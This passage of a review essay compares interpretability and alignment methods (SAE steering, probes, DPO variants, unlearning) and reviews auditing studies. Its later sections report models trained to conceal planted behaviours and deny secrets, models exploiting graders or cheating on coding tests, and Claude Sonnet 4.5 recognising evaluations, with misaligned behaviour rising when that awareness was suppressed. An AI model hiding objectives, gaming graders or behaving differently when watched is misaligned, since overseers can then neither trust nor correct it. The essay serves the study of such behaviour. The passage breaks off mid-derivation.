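Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without such a restriction, for any network and any algorithm, some $\phi$ will match the two. The proof relies on fairly weak assumptions, such as that different inputs produce different activations. Roughly speaking, a flexible enough $\phi$ can then recover the input from the activation and do the algorithm's computation itself. In their experiments, they used the task of completing sentences like "When Mary and John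 went to the shop, John gave a drink to". With flexible maps, they reached 100% accuracy on language models with random weights, which can't do the task at all.

Keeping $\phi$ linear avoids the problem, but there is evidence that models store some information non-linearly, which a linear map would miss. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complex the map should be. They also found that the map needs less complexity as a model's training progresses, so the complexity it needs could be informative even when the map's accuracy isn't.

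Potts, who helped develop DAS, recommends comparing every result with a random network and requiring the method's solution to work on new kinds of cases. In his experience, the structure that DAS finds in random networks doesn't generalise meaningfully. He concedes that this doesn't fully answer Sutter and colleagues, because a powerful enough non-linear method could also pass a generalisation test. The test is also impossible when the method has trained on every relevant example.

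*Sanity Checks for Distributed Alignment Search*, a small replication, supports Potts on linear methods. It uses BERT, an older language model, on a task in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from another and a negation can reverse the answer. DAS looked for two variables, one for the negation and one for the relation between the key words. Its accuracy in three runs was 0.952, 0.892 and 0.872. With random weights in BERT, the accuracy was at most 0.393. When the replication kept the trained model but shuffled the predicted answers, the accuracy was 0.507, which is about chance. These hypotheses were obviously wrong, so it remains unclear whether DAS can tell the right algorithm from a plausible alternative.

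A method can pass such checks, for example by correctly identifying how BERT handles negation, and still do no better than a prompt or a linear probe at a practical task.

### What could still change

Potts also thinks that critics have been impatient. Google DeepMind's team spent about four years on the most ambitious aim of mechanistic research, which is to reverse-engineer large language models completely, and he suggests that it might take 40 or even 400. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks the aim has failed for good, but a less convincing reason to keep choosing SAEs over linear probes in the meantime.

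Further research should also ease some of the limits more than others. Smith and colleagues report that Matryoshka SAEs, which make a small change to the loss, substantially reduce feature absorption. More data also makes dictionaries more reproducible. No new design can get around the information argument, although a better dictionary could still provide a useful inductive bias. Smith and colleagues say it is extremely hard to tell a fundamental problem from a fixable one.

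Korznikov and colleagues describe their findings as a critique of how people evaluate SAEs, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". A score that random features can nearly match doesn't show that the trained features are worthless, since the score may be a poor measure of feature quality. But SAE researchers had used those same scores as evidence that their features were real, and this defence undermines that evidence too. The harmful-intent study avoids this problem because it tested whether a probe could recognise harmful requests.

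That study also gives a reason to limit the pessimism. The winning linear probe read the same activations as the SAE, so they contained the information and a simple internal method could use it. In AxBench, too, ReFT-r1, which uses a single direction trained on labels, steered far better than the SAE. Marks would not count the probe as a success for interpretability, since it can classify without anyone understanding the direction it uses. By that standard, the poor results are evidence against methods that try to explain a model's internals, SAEs in particular, but not against using activations directly.

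## Does the ranking change when both sides get the same effort?

If unequal tuning produced a ranking, equal tuning should remove it. The other explanations predict that most of the ranking will remain, because more tuning doesn't change what a benchmark rewards or add features that an SAE lacks. In the SAE-probing project, extra work on the baseline removed the SAEs' lead. Researchers have now run the reverse test on SAE steering, putting the extra work into the method that had lost.

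"The same effort" can mean running every method with identical settings or searching for good settings for each method separately. Only the second is equal tuning, since settings that suit one method can make another perform badly.

### A second attempt at SAE steering

Jørgensen and Hansen suspected that SAEs did badly on AxBench because of the labels on their features. AxBench takes its concepts from Neuronpedia, a website where language models have described each feature. In May 2026, they replaced these descriptions with tags that people had chosen for posts on eleven Stack Exchange forums, on subjects such as cooking, law and sports. A question might have the tags "baseball" and "mlb".

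Their pipeline treats every SAE feature as a small classifier. It computes the share of a post's tokens on which the feature is active, and predicts the tag if that share exceeds a threshold $\tau$. It then scores each pair of feature and tag by

$$F1^c = \max_\tau \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + w\,FP + FN}, \qquad w = \frac{(1-\pi_0)\,\pi}{\pi_0\,(1-\pi)}$$

$TP$ counts the tagged posts that the feature picks out, $FP$ the untagged posts it picks out, and $FN$ the tagged posts it misses. The share of posts with the tag is $\pi$. With $w = 1$, this is the ordinary F1 score. The calibrated version gives the score the feature would get if a fraction $\pi_0$ of posts had the tag, so scores for common and rare tags can be compared.

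Jørgensen and Hansen set $\pi_0$ to 0.001. Suppose 100 of 10,000 posts have a tag, and a feature is active on 60 of them and on 20 posts without the tag. Its ordinary F1 score is 120 / (120 + 20 + 40) = 0.67. The calibrated score counts each false alarm about ten times, which gives 0.33. The pipeline therefore favors features that are rarely active outside their topic.

Next, the pipeline discards tags with fewer than 50 posts and features with a low "output score". *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) introduced this score to predict whether amplifying a feature will affect what the model writes. The pipeline then keeps the 50 best remaining pairs.

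Jørgensen and Hansen steered layers 17 and 32 of the larger Gemma model. For each pair, they tried 20 strengths on 20 instructions. They chose the strength using three quarters of the instructions, scored it on the rest, and repeated this over many splits. They had adjusted the pipeline by hand using layer 32 and seven of the forums, so layer 17 and the other four forums were a fair test of it.

On several forums, the SAE did about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, where LoRA scored 0.602 and 0.580 on this model and the SAE scored 0.191 and 0.140. Prompting stayed ahead and also improved, possibly because the model understands a short tag better than a Neuronpedia description. In AxBench, prompting averaged 1.07 on this model, 0.91 points ahead of the SAE. If the SAE now matches LoRA's old average, the gap would be 0.48 had prompting not improved. Because prompting did improve, the new pipeline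 closed about half of the original gap at most.

The SAE brought up the intended concept nearly as often as prompting did. It lost points mainly because the steering damaged the rest of the answer. When the model was steered with a "China" feature and asked for places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, it recommended sights in Beijing. The judge gave that answer 2 for concept and 0 for instruction, so its overall score was 0.

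### More effort or easier concepts

Jørgensen and Hansen say that AxBench used one steering strength for all features, while they chose one for each. Using a single strength would seriously handicap SAEs, but Wu and colleagues say they chose the strength separately for every concept, and they plot the distribution of the best values. Their account of AxBench is more likely to be right because they ran the experiment. If so, the two searches differ only in size. AxBench tried 14 strengths and chose between them on 5 instructions, while Jørgensen and Hansen tried 20 and chose on 15. By the best-of-$n$ calculation, going from 14 candidates to 20 raises the expected best score by only 0.16 standard deviations.

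A control experiment also suggests that the search for strengths mattered little. Jørgensen and Hansen tested 100 random features with their Neuronpedia labels and got scores largely consistent with AxBench's. However, they fixed each feature's activity at a set value, while AxBench's main results come from adding the feature's direction to the activations. In Wu and colleagues' tests, fixing the value scored 0.088 and adding the direction scored 0.165, so the larger search could have made up for a worse way of steering. But there is no sign that the larger search makes SAEs do well on AxBench's own concepts.

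Most of the improvement must then come from the choice of features and concepts. The features that the pipeline selected steered better than random ones even with their old Neuronpedia labels, so it finds features with more influence on the output. But the pipeline also chooses which concepts are tested. AxBench requires the SAE to attempt all 500 concepts it supplies, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen's pipeline searches a large set of tags and keeps only those that some feature fits well, so it doesn't help someone who wants to steer towards a tag it dropped.

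Wu and colleagues had already tried selecting features with labels while keeping the concepts fixed, which helped detection but not steering. For each concept, they recorded every feature's highest activity on each training text and chose the feature with the best AUROC. The chosen features steered slightly worse in three of the four settings. Both studies chose features by how well they matched labelled text, but only Jørgensen and Hansen's steering improved. Jørgensen and Hansen used texts from people instead of a language model, and a different matching rule. They could also drop concepts that had no good feature, which may have mattered more than either of those differences.

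The comparison with LoRA is also uneven. Jørgensen and Hansen took LoRA's score from AxBench and didn't run LoRA on the new tags, which raised prompting's score and might have raised LoRA's too. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* reports a higher result for LoRA, which suggests that the AxBench score may be low. The SAE result has not carried over to another model family, as Jørgensen and Hansen didn't manage to steer Llama-3.1-8B well with publicly available SAEs.

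AxBench includes a comparison with equal search. For the smaller Gemma model, Wu and colleagues list 192 combinations of settings each for ReFT-r1 and the linear probe. They chose each method's settings by detection performance on ten concepts. ReFT-r1 then averaged 0.57 on steering and the probe 0.09. The number of settings can't explain this sixfold difference. A better explanation is that ReFT-r1 is trained to produce the concept, while the probe is trained only to recognize it.

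### Features that read and features that write

Arad and colleagues offer a reason why a feature that detects a concept well may not produce it. They distinguish input features, which respond to certain words in the text, from output features, which make the model write certain words. To find out what a feature promotes, they pass its direction through the model's final step, which turns activations into word predictions, and list the 20 tokens that score highest. They then amplify the feature strongly while the model reads the neutral words "In my experience," and compute

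$$S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{steered}} - P_{\text{unsteered}}, \qquad P = \left(1-\frac{r}{|V|}\right)p$$

where $p$ is the probability of the best-placed token on the list, $r$ is its rank among all possible next tokens, and $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary. The output score is high if amplifying the feature makes one of its own tokens a likely next word.

Selecting features by how well they detect a concept, as Wu and colleagues did, can pick the wrong ones for steering, because few features are good at both detecting a concept and steering the output toward it. For example, one feature in layer 8 of the smaller Gemma model is active on the word "primary" but has an output score of almost zero. Amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature in layer 22 promotes "hair" and has an output score of 0.81. At a suitable strength,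 it led the model to continue "She saw" with a fluent sentence about a girl's hair. Most high output scores occur in the last third of the layers.

Arad and colleagues applied the score to AxBench's 500 concepts for each of two layers in the larger Gemma model. They took the scores of the other methods from AxBench:

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, as AxBench reported it | 0.191 | 0.140 |
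| SAE, Arad and colleagues, all features | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, only output scores of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1, AxBench | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA, AxBench | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting, AxBench | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues describe a nearly threefold improvement, but much of it appeared before they filtered any features. At layer 31, three quarters of the rise from 0.140 to 0.470 came from repeating the experiment with all the features. At layer 20, that share was 29%. They suggest that different instructions or the instability of a language-model judge could be responsible. They used Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the judge instead of GPT-4o-mini.

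Arad and colleagues also calculated the score in a way that favours the SAE. AxBench takes the harmonic mean of the three ratings for each answer and then averages over answers. They averaged each rating over five answers first and then took the harmonic mean. If one answer gets 2 for concept, 0 for instruction and 2 for fluency, and another gets 0, 2 and 2, both score 0 in AxBench. Averaging the ratings first gives 1, 1 and 2, for a score of 1.2. This order can raise a score but never lower it, and only the SAE benefited, because the other methods' scores came from AxBench.

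The filter also removes concepts, as Jørgensen and Hansen's pipeline does. At layer 20, the average score was 0.293 over all features and 0.546 over those that passed the filter. Scores can't be negative, so at most 54% of the features passed. The SAE score that comes close to ReFT-r1's therefore covers roughly half of the 500 concepts or fewer, while ReFT-r1's covers all of them. The filter is still useful to someone who can choose among several features for a concept. But Jørgensen and Hansen found that it added only modestly to their results, so the distinction between reading and writing doesn't explain most of their gain. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also reports that the features with the highest statistical scores aren't the best for steering, and suggests adding features whose directions resemble a probe's.

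Anyone who picks features by a score also needs the score to be repeatable. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (July 2026), van der Ben, Roch and colleagues tested whether this holds for automated interpretability scores, which rate a language model's description of each feature. They varied the texts, the random sample of examples, the describing model and the wording of the description, and compared the effects on the scores with the effect of changing the SAE's design. For one score on a small model, the random sample accounted for 59% of the variance and the design for less than 7%. On three of the four scores, the ten best features in one sample overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as two random sets of ten would.

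This random variation mostly cancels when researchers average over a few hundred features, so it harms the choice of individual features more than comparisons of averages. The choice of texts can also shift the averages, and one score's average on the small model ranged from 0.567 to 0.705 depending on their source. A team could therefore gain as much by trying several sources and reporting the best as by using a better SAE. The descriptions stayed similar while their scores changed, so the study gives no reason to think AxBench's concept names were arbitrary.

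### Twenty ways to train on preferences

Similar comparisons exist for methods that align a model by training it, and there it is easier to give both sides the same treatment. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of replies to the same prompt $x$, a preferred reply $y^w$ and a rejected one $y^l$. It minimises

$$\log(1+e^{-\Delta}), \qquad \Delta = \beta\left[\log\frac{p(y^w\mid x)}{p_0(y^w\mid x)} - \log\frac{p(y^l\mid x)}{p_0(y^l\mid x)}\right]$$

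where $p$ is the probability under the model in training and $p_0$ the probability under a fixed reference copy. Researchers have since proposed many changes to this formula, usually with a reported gain over DPO, which makes DPO the baseline here.

In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) compared DPO with 19 variants in the same software. Li trained a Qwen 2.5 model with 1.5 billion weights five times with each method, using different random seeds. DPO solved 49.8% of the 1,319 school maths problems in the GSM8K test. No variant did significantly better after a correction for the 19 comparisons, and one, SimPO, did significantly worse, by 11.5 percentage points. In *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (2026), four variants also failed to beat DPO consistently at writing product reviews.

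Some variants may still be slightly better than DPO. The best one in Li's comparison, ORPO, was 4.1 points ahead with a $p$-value of 0.013, but the correction required 0.0026. Li later found a bug that suppressed the differences between seeds and re-ran some of the methods. In the new runs, the variant IPO was 3.2 points ahead of DPO, with standard deviations of 0.2 and 0.6 over three seeds. Gains of this size are plausible, but the study was too small to confirm them.

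Li gave every method the same settings, including a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ and a $\beta$ of 0.1. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik (2026) found that DPO's results depend strongly on both settings, which need tuning for each model, dataset and goal. The shared $\beta$ seems especially unfair to SimPO, which needs a larger $\beta$ because it divides each log-probability by the length of the reply, making the numbers much smaller. *Pre-DPO* (2025) searched values from 0.005 to 1 for DPO but from 2 to 2.5 for SimPO. Li's value is well within the range for DPO but only one-twentieth of the lowest value tried for SimPO.

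*Pre-DPO* comes closer to equal tuning. It tried 7 settings for DPO and 12 for SimPO, then tried 4 learning rates with each method's best two settings, for a total of 15 DPO runs and 20 SimPO runs. The five extra runs give SimPO an advantage of only about 0.13 standard deviations. Nobody has run a search like that for all 20 methods in Li's study, so the study shows only that most changes to DPO's formula help little when the settings stay fixed.

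The ranking also changed with the size of the model. With 1.5 billion weights, ordinary fine-tuning on worked solutions reached 54.4%. It beat DPO and the other methods that learn from stored preference pairs, and lost only to a form of reinforcement learning, which reached 58.0%. With 7 billion weights, fine-tuning came last at 76.4%. SimPO came first at 85.8%, using the same settings that had seemed to cause its poor results.

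Much of SimPO's lead over fine-tuning at that size depends on how the benchmark scores answers. The main score counts only answers in the required format. With more flexible scoring, SimPO falls 4.9 points to about 80.9% and fine-tuning rises 3.9 points to about 80.3%. Nearly all of the 9.4-point lead disappears without any tuning, so the scoring method explains more of this gap than tuning effort does.

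### Unlearning with a search for every method

Unlearning methods try to remove particular knowledge from a trained model and leave the rest intact. The simplest is gradient ascent, which trains the model to make the unwanted answers less likely. GADiff adds ordinary training on examples the model should retain. More elaborate methods include NPO, which adapts DPO's formula by treating unwanted answers as rejected replies, and RMU, which disrupts the model's activations on the unwanted material.

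*Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (Chew, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared nine methods on two models that process images and text, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B. Five of the eight earlier benchmarks it lists used the same settings for every method. To show why this is a problem, the paper tested RMU and KL Min, another variant of gradient ascent, on LLaVA at the same two learning rates. RMU clearly won at $10^{-5}$, where KL Min seemed to do nothing, but KL Min won by a wide margin at $5\times10^{-5}$.

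They then searched for good settings for each method separately. They ranked the methods by average accuracy on the knowledge to keep minus average accuracy on the knowledge to remove, using examples that were not in the training data. Their results give these differences, in percentage points:

| Method | LLaVA | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| GADiff | 60.9 | 53.6 |
| SCRUB | 31.1 | 59.0 |
| IDK | 34.4 | 31.4 |
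| KL Min | 34.0 | 0.6 |
| RMU | 17.9 | 31.3 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | −0.6 |
| NPO | −0.1 | −1.2 |

GADiff, one of the oldest and simplest methods, came first on LLaVA and second on Qwen. But it also reduced LLaVA's accuracy at classifying images it should still recognise from 72% to 48%, a drop that is not apparent from its average. KL Min and RMU still rank in opposite orders on the two models, so the search removed a misleading result but did not show which of the two is better in general.

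NPO may have ranked last because Chew and colleagues ran it without training on retained examples. Its scores are almost the same as those of gradient ascent, which has no such training, and according to *Forget What Comes Next* (2026), NPO can be used with or without it. If so, the result mainly shows how much that training matters. Adding it to gradient ascent, as GADiff does, raised the score on LLaVA by 61 points.

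Other unlearning papers tune each method separately but don't always try the same number of settings for each. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) tried 7 settings for GADiff, 12 for NPO and 21 for RMU, but didn't tune gradient ascent beyond the standard training schedule. If settings differ by 2 points, as in the earlier example, the extra tries give RMU an advantage of about 1.1 points over GADiff. That is enough to decide a close comparison but far smaller than the differences in the table above.

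Even when methods get equal budgets, researchers still have to choose a rule for picking each method's best run. *Forget What Comes Next* gave every method nine runs on one of its tests, but it warns that this rule can change the ranking. A rule that puts more weight on forgetting will favour different runs from one that puts more weight on retention. *Learning What to Forget* (2026) gave each method five learning-rate trials and picked the best by a cheap substitute score, because one full evaluation cost about $180 in fees for the language-model judge. If the substitute score favours some methods over others, the final comparison will also favour them.

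### Which gaps closed

The gap between DPO and its variants closed most completely, although the test gave the methods equal settings rather than equal tuning. In unlearning, a plain method beat most newer ones when each was tuned separately. Both results fit the usual tuning explanation, that an elaborate method's advantage disappears once the comparison is fair.

The gap between SAE steering and prompting shrank by at most half, and an unknown part of that reduction came from dropping concepts that no feature fitted. Tuning in the narrow sense, the search over strengths, made no visible difference. Choosing features with labelled examples closed most of the detection gap in AxBench but did not change the steering gap. ReFT-r1 also kept its lead over the linear probe when the searches were of equal size.

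Two more experiments would show how much of the SAE's improvement came from effort. One is to run LoRA, ReFT-r1 and difference-in-means on Jørgensen and Hansen's tags, with the same search over strengths for each method that has a strength setting. The other is to pick tags at random, before looking at any features, and run the full SAE pipeline on all of them. If the SAE still came close to LoRA on the random tags, SAEs would have been underrated in AxBench because too little effort went into them. If its score fell back towards 0.2, the choice of concepts would explain most of the gain.

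## Do elaborate methods win where labels and visible evidence are missing?

Extra work on SAE steering closed at most half of its gap to prompting, so something other than effort has to explain the rest. SAEs and similar methods should beat simple baselines on discovery tasks if the benchmarks are responsible, but struggle there too if the methods have real limits. In these tasks, nobody has named the concept or supplied labelled examples, and the evidence isn't visible in the text.

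Researchers ran several tests of this kind in 2025 and 2026. Each removed some of the plain methods' advantages but left others in place, which limits what we can conclude from the results.

### Predicting the effect of a prompt edit

In August 2026, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested tools that read activations on behaviour that nobody had planted. The work came from Anthropic and its fellowship programme. The team judged an explanation of a model's behaviour by whether it helps to predict what the model will do when the prompt changes. Their pipeline, CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), has four steps:

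1. Sample: the target model answers thousands of prompts, 30 times each. Most of the prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.
2. Screen: Claude Opus 4.6 reads the answers and picks out surprising behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of them. It also writes a yes-or-no question for deciding whether an answer shows the behaviour.
3. Investigate: an agent edits the prompt in 10 to 15 different ways. After each edit, the target model answers another 30 times, and a separate model counts how often the behaviour occurs.
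4. Verify: a judge model scores how well these experiments support the agent's explanation, and the team keeps investigations that score at least 8 out of 10.

In one conversation, a user asked Gemma-3-27B to explain a script containing the function randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random number below 1 by the first value, rounds down and adds the second, so randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9, and it misstated the range in 26 of 30 answers. When the agent renamed the parameters to a and b, the error occurred in only 1 of 30, which shows that Gemma had relied on the names instead of the arithmetic.

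The team turned such experiments into claims that a particular edit changes how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. They labelled a claim true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15. The false claims are also plausible, since the agent had chosen to test them. After filtering, 1,294 claims about Gemma remained.

A predictor agent then read the original conversation and a claim, and estimated the probability that the claim was true. Some predictors could also make up to five calls to one of three tools:

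- An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about activations that it receives as input.
- A natural-language autoencoder (NLA) describes a single activation in words. Its training rewards descriptions that contain enough information to rebuild the activation.
- An SAE lists the 15 most active features at each chosen token, with their labels.

These are the AUROC scores for three different models in the role of predictor:

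| Information available | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With SAE | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved on reading the transcript, and two made Gemini perform distinctly worse. The result was the same with Qwen3-8B as the target model. Too little tuning is unlikely to explain this. The team varied the number of calls and tokens, rewrote the instructions by hand, and had Claude Fable 5 spend a night optimising the prompts and settings for each tool. They also had good reason to want the tools to succeed, because all four team members had helped to develop activation oracles and three had worked on the NLA.

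The tools' output usually described both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, which the transcript already showed, but it almost never connected the two. A judge model searched the NLA's descriptions for a statement that the edited feature causes the behaviour and found one for 3 of 479 true claims (0.6%). Weaker hints appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, but adding them to a prediction from the transcript raised its AUROC by only 0.001.

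The NLA's descriptions sometimes misled the predictor. In one case, a user asked what kinds of goals streamers set on Twitch, a video site, without naming a channel. Gemma looked up the channel "xqc", a name it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool in the prompt. The descriptions mentioned famous streamers, so the predictor wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference. Without the NLA, the predictor had noticed that the name appeared nowhere else in the prompt. In another case, the NLA helped. Gemma had recommended a model that can't generate text for building a chatbot, and nothing in the descriptions suggested that Gemma represented this limitation. The predictor correctly inferred that reminding Gemma what a chatbot does would not change the recommendation.

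These results don't show that the tools fail at discovery, because the task lacks only labelled examples. Each claim names the edit and the behaviour, and the cause is always in the prompt, where the predictor can read it. There may also have been little left for a tool to find. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict how edits would affect their own answers. A model that could draw on its own internal state should have predicted these effects better than a different model trained on the same data, but in both cases the other model did equally well.

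In a blog post about the study, Karvonen and colleagues add that most of the behaviours were simple, such as a coding mistake or an odd choice in a short story. Anthropic uses the tools on harder cases, such as a model writing code to fool a grader. In those cases, researchers often want to know what the model believed, and they can't check the answer by running an edited prompt. More sophisticated behaviour may also have clearer internal representations. Karvonen and colleagues still don't find the failure on simple cases encouraging, and they recommend treating causal claims based on these tools as only suggestive. Most case studies in Anthropic's safety reports don't compare the tools with simply reading the transcript, so it is generally unclear how much the tools contributed.

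A defender of interpretability tools could reply that they are meant for generating hypotheses, while CHIVE tests whether they help choose between hypotheses. Karvonen and colleagues looked at four published cases in which an NLA had suggested the cause of a strange behaviour, such as a model answering an English prompt in Russian because its fine-tuning data contained translated prompts with untranslated replies. They gave two older Claude models a description of each behaviour and asked them to guess the cause. In every case, both models named the right cause within three guesses in at least 6 of 10 attempts. Four cases are very few, and the people who wrote the descriptions already knew the answers. But if a language model can guess the cause from the behaviour alone, the case is weak evidence that the NLA was needed to find it.

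### Comparing two models

Model diffing, the search for unexpected differences between two models, is closer to real discovery because nobody says in advance what differs. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, February 2026) compares a simple method with an elaborate one. Both methods start from two models' answers to the same 1,000 WildChat prompts and produce hypotheses such as "model A uses tables more often".

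In the plain pipeline, a language model lists the differences between each pair of answers. Similar differences are then grouped, and a language model summarises each group as a hypothesis. The elaborate pipeline passes the answers through a third model with an SAE, looks for features that are active much more often on one model's answers than on the other's, and turns those features into hypotheses. The SAE is applied only to the third model's activations, not to those of the two models being compared.

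A judge model tested each hypothesis on 500 new prompts. If $n_+$ is the number of answer pairs in which the behaviour is stronger in the model that the hypothesis names, and $n_-$ the number in which it is stronger in the other one, then

$$\text{frequency} = \frac{n_+ + n_-}{500}, \qquad \text{accuracy} = \frac{n_+}{n_+ + n_-}$$

A hypothesis's accuracy and frequency can differ a lot. One comparison used a Qwen model fine-tuned on risky financial advice. The hypothesis that the model gives harmful advice had an accuracy of 100% but a frequency of 3.4%, or about 17 of the 500 prompts.

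The pipelines' hypotheses scored about the same on accuracy and frequency, and language models rated them about equally interesting, but the SAE pipeline's were less abstract. When two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite differed in their use of tables, the plain pipeline reported that one version "uses tables to present organized and structured information", while the SAE pipeline reported more pipe and hyphen characters. These hypotheses scored 3.0 and 1.33 respectively on a five-point scale of abstraction. Each pipeline also found differences the other missed. Only the plain pipeline detected that the risky-advice model's answers were much shorter (68 tokens on average, against 496 for the original), and only the SAE pipeline explicitly identified one Gemini version's greater use of mathematical notation.

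The SAE tied here after losing by a wide margin on AxBench, so removing the named concept and the labels seems to have helped it. But under the benchmark explanation, it should have won. A team that already has a language model to read the answers gains little from the SAE beyond an extra source of low-level details.

In a third comparison, researchers had fine-tuned one copy of Gemma-2-9B to assume that the user is a woman. Both pipelines missed this. They detected that the copy's answers were shorter and sometimes broken, a real difference but only a side effect of the training.

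No analysis of those answers, whether by a language model, an SAE or a person, could have done much better, because analysis can't add information to the answers, just as an SAE can't add any to an activation. If the model gives the same answers whichever gender it assumes, they contain no information about that gender. In this experiment they probably contained very little. The assumed gender could affect the answers to only a few WildChat prompts, and Kempf and colleagues found that even on those it did so rarely and inconsistently. They suggest that access to the model's internals could plausibly have revealed the assumption.

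### Planted secrets and auditing games

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), who trained the gender model, had already tried looking inside it in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*. They fine-tuned it on questions where the user's gender is relevant, such as health questions, and taught it to deny knowing the gender. A smaller model then had to guess the gender. It guessed better with help from an SAE or the logit lens, which applies a model's final step to activations from an earlier layer and lists the words they point to. Both tools could reveal the gender even while the model was refusing to answer.

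Prefilling worked better still. The auditor writes the beginning of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and lets the model continue. Prefilling and a similar trick, in which the model continues the user's message, succeeded more than 90% of the time on the user's gender and on a second type of secret, an instruction hidden in code. No method worked well on the third type, a secret word, when the auditor asked for it directly. The activation-reading tool found something that the model's ordinary answers concealed, but a simpler method with no access to activations found it more reliably. The guesser knew that the secret was the user's gender and had only two options, so this wasn't discovery either.

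Auditing games come closer, because the auditors don't know what they are looking for. Researchers plant a behaviour in a model, and auditors who weren't involved try to identify it. In a 2025 game run by Sam Marks and colleagues, three of four human teams found that a model had a hidden objective of exploiting flaws in how it was graded. SAEs were among their methods. But the auditors also had the training data, with some obviously suspicious documents in it, so some of the solutions amounted to a clever text search.

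Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built a repeatable game with a Claude Haiku 4.5 agent as the auditor. They planted 14 behaviours, such as inventing citations or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, in 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, and trained the models not to confess. The agent could make ten guesses at the end of each run. It identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs when it could use only ordinary chat.

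The best tool raised this to 58.0% without using activations. Another language model writes many different openings of texts, and the target model continues them outside the chat format. When the agent had to write the openings itself, it did no better than with chat alone, partly because it didn't use the tool in two thirds of the runs. This simple method therefore ranked first only when the agent had help using it. The developers had also worked on the internal tools, including several stages of filtering for the SAE and the activation oracle.

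The benefit of the internal tools depended on how the models had been trained. With the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing, the tools raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained on documents describing the behaviour, but by less than one percentage point on models trained on example conversations. With the stronger kind, they made the agent slightly worse on both types of model. SAEs and the logit lens provided little benefit on any of the models.

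The SAE did help in some cases. One set of models expressed scepticism about AI regulation when discussing specific laws. The agent found this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with the SAE, whose features pointed it towards government and regulation. However, it succeeded in 14 runs with an activation oracle, and in 15 with each of two tools that work without activations. In another case, the SAE showed features about programming contests, which were directly relevant to a model that cheats on coding tests, but the agent kept asking general questions about coding and puzzles and didn't find the cheating.

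Auditing games may also make internal tools look better than they are. Fine-tuning a model on one narrow behaviour often leaves traces in its activations even on unrelated text, so an auditor can look for concepts unrelated to that text. Cywiński and colleagues found this in an early version of their secret-word models, where internal tools were unrealistically effective until the researchers mixed unrelated conversations into the training data. In CHIVE, by contrast, the cause of a behaviour is an ordinary part of the prompt, so it doesn't stand out. This may be why the same kinds of tools helped in auditing games and failed in CHIVE.

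### Steering Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 are better evidence for the value of internal access, because the model was developed normally and had no planted behaviour. When researchers subtracted the direction for test awareness, the model's measured rate of misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to roughly 8%.

They probably could not have got that figure from the answers alone, because the model recognised so many of the tests. The obvious alternative was to write more realistic tests, but the model could also recognise text written by a language model, so most of the easy ways to produce them would not have worked.

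SAEs contributed to the investigation. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that features for "fake or suspicious content" and for "rationalism and AI safety" grew stronger during training and were also active when the model read emails designed to tempt it into blackmail. *Tim Hua's Shortform* says the researchers steered the model both with SAE features and with directions from contrasting prompts. Steering made the model mention being tested less often, and sometimes made misaligned responses more frequent.

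SAE features did not steer better than the simple direction. Google DeepMind's interpretability team says that in 2024, when it was working on SAEs, it would have predicted that they would make it easier to steer against a concept as abstract as awareness of being tested. The researchers also didn't need an SAE to suspect the problem, since people had expected for years that models would recognise tests, and Sonnet 4.5 often mentioned being tested in its answers. They had a suspected concept and a few contrasting prompts, which is what a simple method needs.

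The 8% figure is uncertain because the subtracted direction might have contained something besides test awareness that itself caused misbehaviour, although Google DeepMind's team doubts this. In its assessment of the later Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model's internal representations still seem to largely distinguish tests from real use, with only modest effects on behaviour so far.

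### Access and elaboration

The Sonnet 4.5 case supports the value of access to a model's internals, since the researchers had to change activations to get their result. But they didn't need an elaborate method, because subtracting one set of activations from another was enough. Similarly, in the harmful-intent study, a linear probe on raw activations beat one on SAE features.

*Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) tested the two separately on 720 fine-tuned copies of Gemma-2-2B. Each model received ten facts, for example about a car, and answered a yes-or-no question, such as whether to buy it. Its answer followed a hidden rule that depended on one to four of the facts. A third of the models learned to explain their rule correctly, a third learned to give a false explanation based on irrelevant facts, and a third were not trained to explain it. An auditing agent saw a model's answers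 to ten inputs and had to predict its answers to 90 others.

Zhong and colleagues first derive a limit on what any internal tool can add. Let $Y$ be the model's answer to a new input $X$, $D$ the ten examples, $V$ the model's explanation and $W$ the tool's output. The best possible accuracy with the tool exceeds the best possible accuracy without it by at most

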